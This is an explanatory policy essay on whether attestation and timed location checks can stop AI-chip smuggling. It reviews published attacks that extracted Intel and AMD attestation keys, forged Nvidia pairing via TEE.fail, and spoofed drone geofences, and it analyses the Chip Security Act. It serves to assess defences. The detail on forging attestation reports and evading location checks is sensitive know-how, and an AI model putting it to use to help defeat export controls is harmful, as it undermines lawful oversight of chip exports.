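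Rising prices for exploits may also make breaks less visible. In 2007 a hobbyist who defeated the iPhone's locks could expect fame and perhaps a small income. Today a researcher who finds a similar method can sell it for a large sum to a buyer who wants it kept secret. A long gap between public jailbreaks is therefore weaker evidence of a strong lock than it was when hobbyists published almost everything they found.

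### Whose side the owner is on

An obvious objection is that phones are a poor guide to restricted AI chips, because most owners want their phone's protection to work.

The objection holds for the passcode but not for all four locks. Owners themselves attacked the carrier lock and the app restrictions, and both were broken within weeks or months. The Secure Enclave, which owners wanted, lasted longer. This fits the view that an owner's cooperation matters, although the enclave was also a later and better design. The carrier lock and app restrictions are the closer comparison for an AI chip.

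Apple's control over updates also helped against unwilling owners. An iPhone needs approval from an Apple server before it installs a system version, and Apple usually stops approving an old version soon after releasing a new one. Owners who have updated therefore cannot easily go back, though many who wanted a jailbreak deliberately stayed on old versions.

The network connection gives Apple more power over whoever holds the phone. Since 2013, owners have been able to tie an iPhone to an Apple account, so a thief who erases the phone has to get past Apple's activation server before using it. Restricted chips are in a similar position, because the person holding the device wants the lock removed. Tools based on checkm8 later got past the activation screen on older models, but often didn't restore phone calls.

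A stolen phone that cannot connect to a network is worth little except as parts. An AI chip cut off from outside networks loses much less of its value, because a data centre can train a model using only its internal network.

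## Attestation keys in server processors and AI chips

Apple's activation server can keep a stolen iPhone locked because the phone has to prove its identity. Most proposed controls on AI chips depend on a similar proof. An overseas seller needs to know which chip it is communicating with and what firmware the chip runs, and the chip's signed report is often the only evidence. Anyone who obtains the signing key can forge that report without having the chip.

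Intel and AMD were selling processors that signed attestation reports before Nvidia added the feature to its AI chips. Researchers have since extracted signing keys, or the secrets behind them, from both Intel and AMD processors. No one is publicly known to have extracted such a key from an Nvidia AI chip, but a verifier checking what an Nvidia chip is doing usually has to trust the processor beside it too.

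| Attack | Made public | Target | Access needed | Equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage fault injection | 2021 | AMD's secure processor | Open case | Low-cost parts | Secrets behind attestation keys |
| SGX.fail | 2022 | Intel PCs and servers | Software on the attacker's own machine | An inexpensive PC | Attestation keys, a network's master key |
| Tesla unlock | 2023 | AMD processor in cars | Open case | Low-cost parts | Control of the car's computer, paid features |
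| EntrySign | February 2025 | AMD processors | Administrator's software rights | None | Ability to load altered microcode |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Servers with DDR4 memory | Board under a memory module | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Board under a memory module | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Servers with DDR5 memory | Board under a memory module | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys |
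| BadFuse | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan servers | Full software control of the server | None | Secret behind attestation keys |

### What the holder of one key can sign

Of the five certificates that tie an H100's report to Nvidia, the chip supplies two and the driver supplies the rest. Gu and colleagues list them, from the chip upwards:

- The attestation certificate holds the public key for checking the report.
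- The device identity certificate holds the public key that matches the private identity key in that chip's fuses. The private identity key signs the attestation certificate.
- The provisioner certificate belongs to the Nvidia authority that signs device identity certificates.
- The model certificate connects that authority to the root.
- The root certificate is Nvidia's own.

The verifier checks each certificate with the public key in the one above it. If every check succeeds, that shows only that someone with the right private key signed the report. The verifier concludes that the signer was a genuine Nvidia chip, which is a sound conclusion as long as the key never leaves the chip.

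An owner who extracted the identity key could create a new attestation key, sign a certificate for it, and use the new key to sign a report listing any firmware. The certificates above the stolen key would still be genuine, so the false report would pass every signature check.

Nvidia could revoke the device's certificate, but an owner who extracts a key from their own chip has no reason to report it. The false reports would keep passing unless the verifier noticed that the same chip seemed to answer from two places at once.

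An attacker with a stolen identity key can sign reports for only one chip. The owner of the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case would need 2,400 keys to send false reports for all of them, provided the verifier recorded which chip each report came from. Intel designed its first attestation scheme to prevent such record-keeping.

### Intel kept trusting machines with a known flaw

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that the operating system cannot read. An enclave written by Intel signs reports about the others with an attestation key. To protect users' privacy, SGX used a group signature, which proves that a genuine Intel processor signed a report but doesn't reveal which one. An attacker with one stolen key could therefore pose as many machines. *SGAxe* (2020) extracted an attestation key and used it to pass off fake enclaves as genuine.

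The disc industry had relied on SGX after its trouble with PC players. PowerDVD, the only program licensed to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC, kept its disc keys in an enclave. In *SGX.Fail*, Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues extracted the attestation keys from an outdated PC using a flaw that other researchers had already published. They then ran PowerDVD's code outside any enclave and used the attestation keys to sign a false report that it was inside one. The server that issued disc keys accepted the report and sent them the keys.

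Intel's system had correctly marked the PC as out of date. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, accepted out-of-date machines anyway, because most customers would not install a firmware update just to watch a film.

The group also broke the Secret Network, a blockchain that promised private transactions. Every computer in the network kept the same master key in an SGX enclave, so one vulnerable computer could expose everyone's past transactions. The researchers bought an affected machine, joined the network in the ordinary way and extracted the key. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* gives the dates:

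- 5 December 2021: other researchers privately report the flaw to Intel.
- 9 August 2022: the flaw becomes public.
- 1 October 2022: the SGX.Fail group confirms that it affects the Secret Network and warns the developers.
- 4 October 2022: the network stops admitting new computers.
- 29 November 2022: Intel renews trust in SGX, so that its attestation service can tell patched machines from vulnerable ones.

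Vulnerable machines could join for 56 days after the flaw became public. Intel took another 56 days to update its attestation service, and had originally planned to wait until March 2023. An attacker only had to join before the October cut-off and could extract the master key from the saved data later. The network's developers estimated that 4 per cent of the computers registered by then were potentially vulnerable. That figure leaves out anyone who had prepared the attack without registering.

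Intel delayed because its fixes reached owners slowly. It sent new microcode (the code inside a processor that carries out its instructions) to motherboard makers, who tested it and added it to their own firmware updates. Van Schaik and colleagues tracked how six makers responded to six serious flaws and found that updates covered half of the makers' products about 52 days after a flaw became public. Owners then had to install the updates, often by hand.

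If Intel had rejected unpatched machines at once, it would have locked out honest customers who had no update to install. The seller of a restricted AI chip would face the same choice after every serious flaw, with more money at stake, since a rejected report could idle a whole data centre.

### AMD's keys for each firmware version

AMD's equivalent for servers, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine from the company operating the server. A small controller called the AMD Secure Processor signs the reports. In earlier versions of the scheme, each chip's signing key never changed, so an attacker could reinstall flawed firmware, extract the key, and sign a report listing the newest firmware.

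Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD tried to prevent this by giving each firmware version its own key. The chip starts from a secret number in its fuses, the root seed, and repeatedly puts it through a hash that nobody can practically reverse. Firmware versions run from 0 to 255. For version v,

seed(v) = the root seed, hashed 255 − v times

The real system repeats this for three layers of code. Hashing version 11's seed once more gives version 10's seed, but nobody can calculate version 11's seed from version 10's. If attackers extract a key from version 10, they can calculate the keys for every older version but not for version 11. A verifier that accepts only version 11 is therefore safe, unless the attackers obtain the root seed, from which they can calculate every key.

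According to Shen and Qin, Robert Buhren and colleagues obtained the seeds in 2021 with fault injection. They disturbed the supply voltage to make the secure processor skip a signature check and accept altered firmware that carried the highest version number. The attack worked on three generations of AMD processors, including EPYC Milan, the first to support SEV-SNP. Milan went on sale in March 2021, so its protection lasted less than a year against an attacker who could open the case.

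In August 2023, three researchers from the Technical University of Berlin and an independent researcher, Oleg Drokin, used the same kind of attack on the AMD processor in a Tesla's entertainment computer. Tesla sells some features, such as heated rear seats, by switching them on in software. With cheap, widely available parts, the group took control of the computer and turned on the heated seats without paying. They also extracted a key that identifies the car to Tesla's network.

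The Tesla lock resembles a licence lock for an AI chip. The owner had the hardware, wanted to unlock a feature already in it, and attacked a processor whose start-up code the maker could not replace. The work was specific to each car, so it is probably not worth doing just to avoid paying for heated seats, but that might not deter the owner of a restricted AI chip.

In 2026 Shen and Qin obtained the root seed from a Milan processor by software alone. They needed full control of the server, including its stored firmware, which an owner has by default. Their attack starts from a boot ROM flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021 without giving details. AMD had relied on the versioned keys to limit the damage, because a chip running old firmware would still have to report the old version. A second flaw, which the researchers call BadFuse, removed that protection by exposing the root seed, which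 let them sign a report for any firmware version. They published code for the complete attack.

Milan's attestation therefore lasted about five years before the first public software attack. The researchers reported the first stage on 6 January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it secret until 12 May. They reported BadFuse on 8 April. AMD replied three weeks later that it saw no need for action, because an attacker first had to exploit the older flaw. That requirement does little to protect a verifier, since the older flaw is in the boot ROM and will remain in every Milan chip already sold.

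### A public example key in AMD's microcode check

AMD processors are meant to accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it. EntrySign, a flaw found by Google researchers, let anyone with administrator rights load their own microcode. It was disclosed in February 2025, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

A signature covers a file's fingerprint, so it protects the file only if nobody can make another file with the same fingerprint. AMD calculated the fingerprint with a function that is unsafe for this purpose once its key is known, and the key was an example printed in a public NIST document. AMD had used that key since its first Zen processors in 2017, and the mistake went unnoticed for more than seven years. Like Sony's reuse of a number, it was a basic error in applying a sound method, and it affected every chip with the same check.

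AMD could repair this flaw. According to Shen and Qin, it issued new microcode and firmware and raised the version numbers, so a verifier can tell from the attestation report whether a server has the fix. On Milan, a verifier can now tell this only if nobody has extracted the server's root seed.

### A small circuit board under a memory module

A server processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or redirect the encrypted traffic.

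Intel's and AMD's server processors use deterministic encryption, which turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext every time. An attacker who only records the encrypted traffic, and has seen the ciphertext for a known value, can therefore recognise that value when it appears again. Doing this while a program is signing something can reveal the program's key. Intel's older design for PCs did not have this weakness, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel accepted weaker encryption so that the server version could protect a terabyte.

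Two teams published interposer attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, in autumn 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that both worked on third-generation Xeon servers, which use the older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory addresses after the server's start-up checks, giving access to protected memory on Intel and AMD machines. WireTap extracted an SGX attestation key just by recording memory traffic.

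Four weeks later, many of the researchers behind WireTap published TEE.fail, which did the same on current servers with DDR5 memory. In the poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report spending under $1,000, using second-hand electronics, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for equipment of this kind. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the operating system. The three minutes cannot include building the equipment, and the owner of a server already controls its operating system.

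The group extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestation keys. The processor had every available update, and Intel's system rated it as fully trusted. They could use that key to sign any report they liked, for SGX or TDX, Intel's newer system for protecting whole virtual machines.

TEE.fail's result on AMD was narrower. The attack extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography program running inside a protected virtual machine. This breaks the virtual machine's secrecy but does not give the attacker AMD's attestation key. Unmitigated Risk's timeline omits this difference and describes TEE.fail as extracting attestation keys from both makers' systems.

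### A genuine Nvidia report from another computer

News reports also described TEE.fail as a break of Nvidia's protection. Attackers could use the extracted keys to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing, the protected mode of its AI chips, as SecurityWeek's *Cloud Security* wrote, but the keys came from the Intel processor. The researchers did not extract an identity or attestation key from an Nvidia chip, read its memory, or forge its signature.

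A customer who rents a protected AI server receives two reports. The Nvidia chip signs one about its identity and firmware. The main processor signs the other, about the virtual machine that controls the chip and runs the customer's software. The customer relies on the processor's report to know that this software is running in a protected virtual machine and that it obtained the Nvidia report from a chip attached to that machine.

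Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, so they could pair it with a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer. They tested this on an application that hosted programming notebooks and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network. Both applications passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any protection.

How much this matters to an export control depends on what the seller wants to know. The seller can still use the Nvidia report to check whether a particular chip exists and runs genuine firmware. But checking what the chip is computing, or which machine it is in, may depend on an Intel or AMD processor that the owner can subvert for under $1,000. A location check has to rule out a similar trick, in which a genuine chip somewhere else sends the reply.

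The cost per chip is also low. The server that Gu and colleagues tested holds eight H100s, so 2,400 chips would fill 300 such servers. One extracted Intel key could sign false processor reports for all 300, unless the verifier noticed that the reports all came from the same processor.

### How Blackwell differs from Hopper

Nvidia followed the H100's generation, Hopper, with Blackwell. The largest change in protection between the two is to NVLink, the fast connection that lets several chips work on one model. Hopper's protected mode for several chips encrypts data between the main processor and each chip but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to avoid slowing it. Someone who could tap NVLink might read or alter data passing between chips.

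Blackwell chips encrypt the data they send each other over NVLink. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much protected mode slows a server with eight B200 chips. Well-configured inference (running a finished model) slowed by about 1 to 3 per cent. Training slowed by 10 to 13 per cent, because the chips exchange much more data during training. A rule requiring protected mode for large training jobs would therefore reduce even an honest owner's output by about a tenth.

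Gu and colleagues explain that a Hopper chip must hold code and data unencrypted in its own memory to work on them. The chip protects them by blocking outside access to that memory. Asad and Grunseid write that Blackwell also keeps data encrypted in the chip's memory, but they measured only speed, not security. It is therefore unproven whether Blackwell's memory would resist a physical attack any better than Hopper's.

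The position of the memory probably matters more on both generations. TEE.fail needed a slot where the researchers could insert a board. Nvidia's data-centre chips have memory stacked inside the same package as the processor, with no slot between them, so an attacker would have to open the package.

A software attack remains possible. Gu and colleagues examined six paths that carry data between the main processor and an H100. On the path for erasing memory, they found no protection for the signals that report a finished erasure, so someone who controlled the host might falsify them. They could not assess the path that carries most customers' work, because Nvidia keeps that software closed. None of their findings, which they reported to Nvidia, gave them the chip's keys.

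Nvidia has since changed parts of the design. Newer drivers use separate keys for commands that erase memory, whereas older ones reused a key from another task. In February 2026, Linux gained its first support for hardware encryption of the link to the main processor, but Hopper and Blackwell still used software to encrypt that traffic as of Nvidia's driver version 590.

*GPUBreach* (2026) describes a direct attack on a graphics chip. The attack uses Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change value, to gain privileges that the chip's user should not have. These privileges do not by themselves give an attacker the identity key, which Gu and colleagues believe only one security controller on the H100 can read. But they could help an attacker interfere with a rule that firmware enforces after the chip has signed its report.

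### Physical attacks fall outside the makers' promises

Intel and AMD did not dispute that TEE.fail worked. Intel replied that it still considers such physical attacks out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Intel also told the researchers that new microcode could not change how its current processors encrypt memory, so servers already sold with those processors will stay exposed even if Intel changes its position.

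The exclusion is reasonable for the customers these companies had in mind. A bank that rents a cloud server worries about hackers, other tenants and dishonest administrators working remotely. It can choose a cloud company that guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff soldered boards under customers' memory. The processor therefore only has to protect the bank against risks that the guards don't cover.

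Others have built on the technology without those guards. The blockchain networks that Chuang and colleagues attacked let anyone with a valid attestation report join from anywhere, so they relied on the chip to withstand attacks by the person holding it. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for proving facts about AI models with Intel processors and H100s, explicitly excludes attacks on the memory connections and attacks that swap one graphics chip for another.

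The holder of a restricted AI chip may be the adversary, as with the blockchain computers. Makers exclude some attacks from their threat models because only the machine's operator could carry them out, but a determined smuggler would consider those attacks first. A certificate or a clean record under such a threat model is therefore weak evidence that the chip would withstand its holder. One answer is to deny the holder physical access with a sealed enclosure around the whole server.

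According to Chuang and colleagues, some of the blockchain networks responded to TEE.fail by checking that a processor was in a secure cloud data centre, and others by accepting only listed processors in places they already trusted. An exporter can use such a list for buyers it trusts, but the control is meant to catch other buyers. An exporter that needs attestation to find out where a chip is would also struggle to check the location before trusting the attestation.

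## Location checks on exported AI chips

The cheapest way to locate a device is to have it report its own position. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, built a lock this way. Its drones calculated their position from GPS signals and compared it with a stored map of airports and other sensitive sites. In the most restricted zones, the firmware prevented takeoff. DJI had introduced the first of these zones by 2014.

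Owners of DJI drones had physical control of both the GPS receiver and the firmware behind the drones' no-fly zones. In August 2015, researchers from the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 demonstrated that a false GPS signal could get a drone past the lock. By the middle of 2017, owners were sharing tools that switched off the zones in the drone's software, and at least one business was selling ready-made modifications. DJI withdrew older firmware from its servers and released updates that closed the flaws, but owners who had already unlocked their drones could refuse the updates. Counted from 2014, the first partial bypass took one to two years, and tools for ordinary owners took about three.

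In January 2025 DJI itself removed the lock in the United States and replaced it with a warning that pilots can dismiss. DJI said the change returned the decision to the pilot, and that the authorities could catch offenders another way because US rules now required drones to broadcast their identity and position. DJI was free to drop the lock because no US law had required it. Nvidia's location software for AI chips also began as a voluntary product.

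Forging a GPS signal costs as little as $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. GPS also works poorly inside a data centre, where the building blocks the satellites' signals. The report compares three ways to locate a chip:

| Method | How it works | Typical accuracy | Weakness if the owner is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
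| Self-reported | The device calculates its own position, for instance by GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Cheap to forge |
| Nearby signals | The device reports the phone masts or Wi-Fi networks it can detect | 50 to 500 metres | Depends on insecure public equipment, and usually needs an added antenna |
| Delay | Servers in known places time the device's replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise, and needs a network of secure servers |

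IAPS considers the two more accurate methods good enough only when a chip's owner is very worried about being caught. It recommends measuring delay when the owner has a moderate reason to cheat.

### Timing a signed reply

To measure delay, a server sends the chip a new random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond (ms) in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. The message and its reply each cover the distance once, so

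greatest possible distance = speed × round-trip time / 2

If a signal takes 1 ms to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 100 km away through ordinary fibre, or 150 km away at the speed of light in a vacuum. For a 10 ms round trip, the limits are 1,000 km and 1,500 km. The larger limit is safer because radio links and some newer hollow fibres carry signals at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

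The owner cannot prepare the signature in advance, because the server has not yet chosen the random number. Delaying the reply makes the chip look farther away, and no change to the software can make the reply arrive sooner than light could carry it.

Suppose a company says its chips are in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore receives their replies within 3 ms of querying them. The chips must be within 450 km of the server. If the company had moved them to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the replies would take at least 26 ms through fibre, or 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Johor can still fail this test, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

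The time the chip takes to produce a signature also increases the greatest possible distance, by 500 to 750 km if it takes 5 ms. The verifier can subtract those 5 ms only if the owner has no way to produce the signature faster.

Several servers can locate a chip more precisely than one server can. Each reply places the chip within a circle around that server, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. If the owner delays some replies, those circles grow, but they still contain the chip.

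A verifier could instead use each delay to estimate distance, which gives a more precise position but is easier to manipulate. The owner can shift the estimated position by delaying replies to some servers and not others. The owner can also use dark fibre, privately controlled cable that avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. Suppose a verifier has learned that replies taking 10 ms usually come from 600 km away. A chip 1,000 km away on a direct private line could reply almost as quickly and appear 400 km closer than it is. This would not mislead a verifier that used the physical limit on signal speed.

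Export enforcement often doesn't require a chip's precise position. IAPS distinguishes finding a chip from the easier problem of showing that it is not in a restricted country. In the Johor example, one quick reply to Singapore rules out China. The test is much harder near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a reply within about 0.9 ms to rule out a chip across the border.

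*The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues for a law requiring location checks and gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km). It describes a prototype that located an Nvidia H100 by timing signals, which a few non-specialist engineers built in several weeks from existing software. In a 2026 test on the newer B200, 169 measurement devices on the public internet placed a server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. These results measure accuracy, which an owner could reduce by interfering with the replies.

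IAPS estimates that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is under $10 each. The estimate does not include the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

### How a chip could pass from the wrong country

A timed reply shows how far away the private key is. If someone has extracted the key from the chip, as happened with the Intel and AMD processors in the previous section, a small computer near the server can reply while the chip runs in another country. The network would accept this reply even if it measured delays perfectly.

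Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by its hardware instead of by a key. Tiny manufacturing differences make some parts of a chip slightly slower than others at reaching memory, and the pattern of delays can serve as a fingerprint. Their method identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but the tests were too small to show how often two chips among hundreds of thousands would look alike. A verifier would also have to prevent an owner from recording one chip's pattern and replaying it on other hardware.

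The timed reply may also come from a device other than the AI chip. The chip sits in a server that has its own processor, network card and software. If one of these signs the timed reply, and the chip proves its identity separately and less often, a computer near the verifier can send the prompt reply while the chip sends the slower proof of identity from another country. The designer can close this gap by having the AI chip itself sign the timed random number.

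Even then, the check doesn't show who is using the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes mandatory location checks, gives the example of a chip in Singapore. It could be part of Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud service, or a Chinese shell company could be using it to train a model. In both cases the chip is where its owner says it is. The November 2026 rule on renting computing power deals with this problem separately.

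An intruder who controls a timing server could also make it report a shorter delay than it measured, and a server that someone had secretly moved would report accurate times from the wrong place. Using several servers with different operators helps if the verifier rejects any server's result that the others contradict.

The easiest way for an owner to avoid the location check is to refuse it by blocking the connection or never installing the software, neither of which takes technical skill. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that owners can route location signals through other computers or disable them "with relative ease". Hoefer is right about disabling them. Routing signals through another computer defeats a system that trusts internet addresses, but if the system times the chip's replies, rerouting only adds delay.

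IAPS also suggests that regulators investigate chips that stop reporting or have never reported. To notice a missing chip, a regulator needs a register of every chip sold, with its buyer and expected location. IAPS thinks that such a register, combined with timed checks, would make large-scale deception impractical for most attackers other than governments.

Many chips would be silent for innocent reasons, such as being broken, in storage, or in data centres that have no outside connection for security reasons. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips were silent for such reasons, investigators would have 1,000 false leads. They could narrow the search by looking for groups, such as 2,400 chips from one buyer that go silent in the same week, rather than scattered failures.

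A new check would also do little about chips that smugglers have already moved. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that a firmware update could locate chips already abroad, but a smuggler has no reason to install one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s to China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the AI computing power in China.

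### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that reports where chips are. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it in December 2025 as an optional update that Nvidia had demonstrated privately. An Nvidia official said the software estimated a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the software could identify the country a chip was in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling. Nvidia made the product, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026.

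Nvidia presents its monitoring software mainly as a tool for running a data centre. The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. It collects readings on power, temperature, workload, memory errors and the connections between chips, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, grouped by site. The agent can read a server's settings but not change them. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects.

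The service also uses attestation to check each chip's firmware once a day or on request, but only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It monitors older Hopper chips without this check, even though the H100 can produce signed reports.

For an H100, the dashboard therefore depends on software with public source code that runs on the owner's computer. An owner who controls that computer could in principle alter the software or feed it false readings. On a Blackwell chip, the attestation report is harder to forge, but a daily firmware check does not by itself prove location. To help prove location, the chip would also have to sign the timed reply, and Nvidia has not explained whether it does.

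Customers could at first decline Nvidia's monitoring software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that this made it unlikely to be a meaningful control on smuggling. Nvidia tightened the terms in early November 2026, while US authorities were investigating one of its customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed, over suspected smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

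On 30 November Nvidia announced a wider requirement, under which neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds specialise in renting out computing power for AI. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool would verify which chips these companies have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia said it would also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

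TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date and did not explain how the audits would verify location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* added that Nvidia had disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalties. Nvidia has some leverage over companies that want to keep buying chips, because it can refuse to supply them, but a shell company that places one large order and then disappears has no future orders to lose.

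The rule also covers only neoclouds, and a shell company like the one in the Malaysian case might not count as one unless it claimed to rent out its chips.

### Chinese suspicions

Chinese officials had objected to tracking before Nvidia offered it. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator called Nvidia to a meeting about the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that the regulator had raised "serious security issues". The regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied building in any such backdoor, a hidden way to gain access to a chip.

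Nvidia could defend Fleet Intelligence by pointing out that the customer installs the agent, anyone can read its code, and it cannot switch a chip off. Customers who can inspect and remove the software have less reason to fear secret tracking, but smugglers can remove it too, which limits its value against them. A hidden tracker would be harder to avoid, but it would confirm the regulator's suspicion and give honest foreign buyers a reason to choose another supplier.

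### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a condition of sale into a legal duty. Eight members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026. As of early December, the latest published full text was a June 2026 amendment from Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and one of the bill's main sponsors.

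That text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, covers chips designed or marketed for data centres. The Commerce Department would have to make sure that exported chips had a "chip security mechanism" that could reliably show whether someone had illegally diverted them. The department could choose among four kinds:

- Periodic inspections or stocktakes at the buyer's approved site.
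- Periodic statements from a US company, or another company the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips and has kept secure control of them.
- Timed location checks through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware.
- Any other method that the department decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a prohibited country.

The law's requirements could differ by region and buyer. A chip could therefore comply without sending a location signal if an inspector counted it or a trusted company vouched for it.

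The bill covers resistance to spoofing only in general terms, such as "reliable", "secure" and "significant confidence". It sets no required accuracy, no minimum cost of attack and no length of time that a mechanism must withstand an attack. The final rule could require companies to tell the department when a check fails to clear a chip, or when they find evidence that someone has tried to disable, falsify or get around the check.

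In a later study, the department would have to look at attacks more closely, assessing how easily owners could tamper with stronger mechanisms and estimating what it would cost to defeat them at scale. A defender needs that cost estimate to decide whether a lock is worth having, but the study would come a year after the first requirement took effect.

| Time after the bill becomes law | What the Commerce Department would do |
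|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require a mechanism on exported chips |
| 2 years | Report on stronger mechanisms, then again each year for three years |
| Up to 4 years | Decide whether to require stronger mechanisms |

If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the first checks would be required by December 2027, but stronger ones might not be required until late 2030. By then, a chip exported at the end of 2027 would have reached the end of the three-year working life that O'Gara and colleagues assume.

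Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July 2025, changes the first deadline from 180 days to one year and deletes a study of how to verify what a chip is computing and how to alter illegally acquired chips. The duty to report failed checks was weakened later. In the March 2026 text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the final rule "includes" this duty, but in the June text it "may include" it.

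Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, criticises the bill as too slow and too weak. She also points out that it asks for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random. An owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand.

The June text does not order the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (a lock that disables a chip outside a permitted area) or hardware changes. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, describes this as a ban on kill switches. The wording is narrower, because it prevents anyone from reading the bill as an instruction to require one but leaves the department's other legal powers unchanged.

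The Korea Times reported that by November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defence bill contained the Chip Security Act. On 3 December the last committee chairman who had to approve the measure agreed to include it in the version that both chambers would vote on. Eastland reported that negotiators had made "minimal changes", but they had not yet published the final text, so its deadlines and wording on spoofing may differ from those in the June version.

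### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to chip tracking in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

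Nvidia's public actions support Foster's account, which alone would be weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass and was describing private conversations. The company had already demonstrated software that estimated a chip's country from delays, and 18 days after Foster's interview it required some customers to use it. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes Nvidia's earlier statement that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop".

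AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the chips already have the hardware they need to communicate, so Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update to enable location checks. According to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, Google's parent company Alphabet already uses a similar system to track its own AI chips between data centres and protect them from theft. Alphabet, though, owns both the chips and the buildings, so its system may face deception by thieves but not by the data-centre operator.

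The association therefore seems wrong to call location checks "infeasible" but partly right to call them "untested." Engineers have shown that they can locate a chip when its owner cooperates, but none of these examples shows a large deployment withstanding attacks by owners who have thousands of chips to hide and months to study the system. The CAIS Action Fund complains that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. A government could test the checks without waiting for a global deployment by paying a team to attack a trial system before the rule takes effect, much as companies test their own networks.

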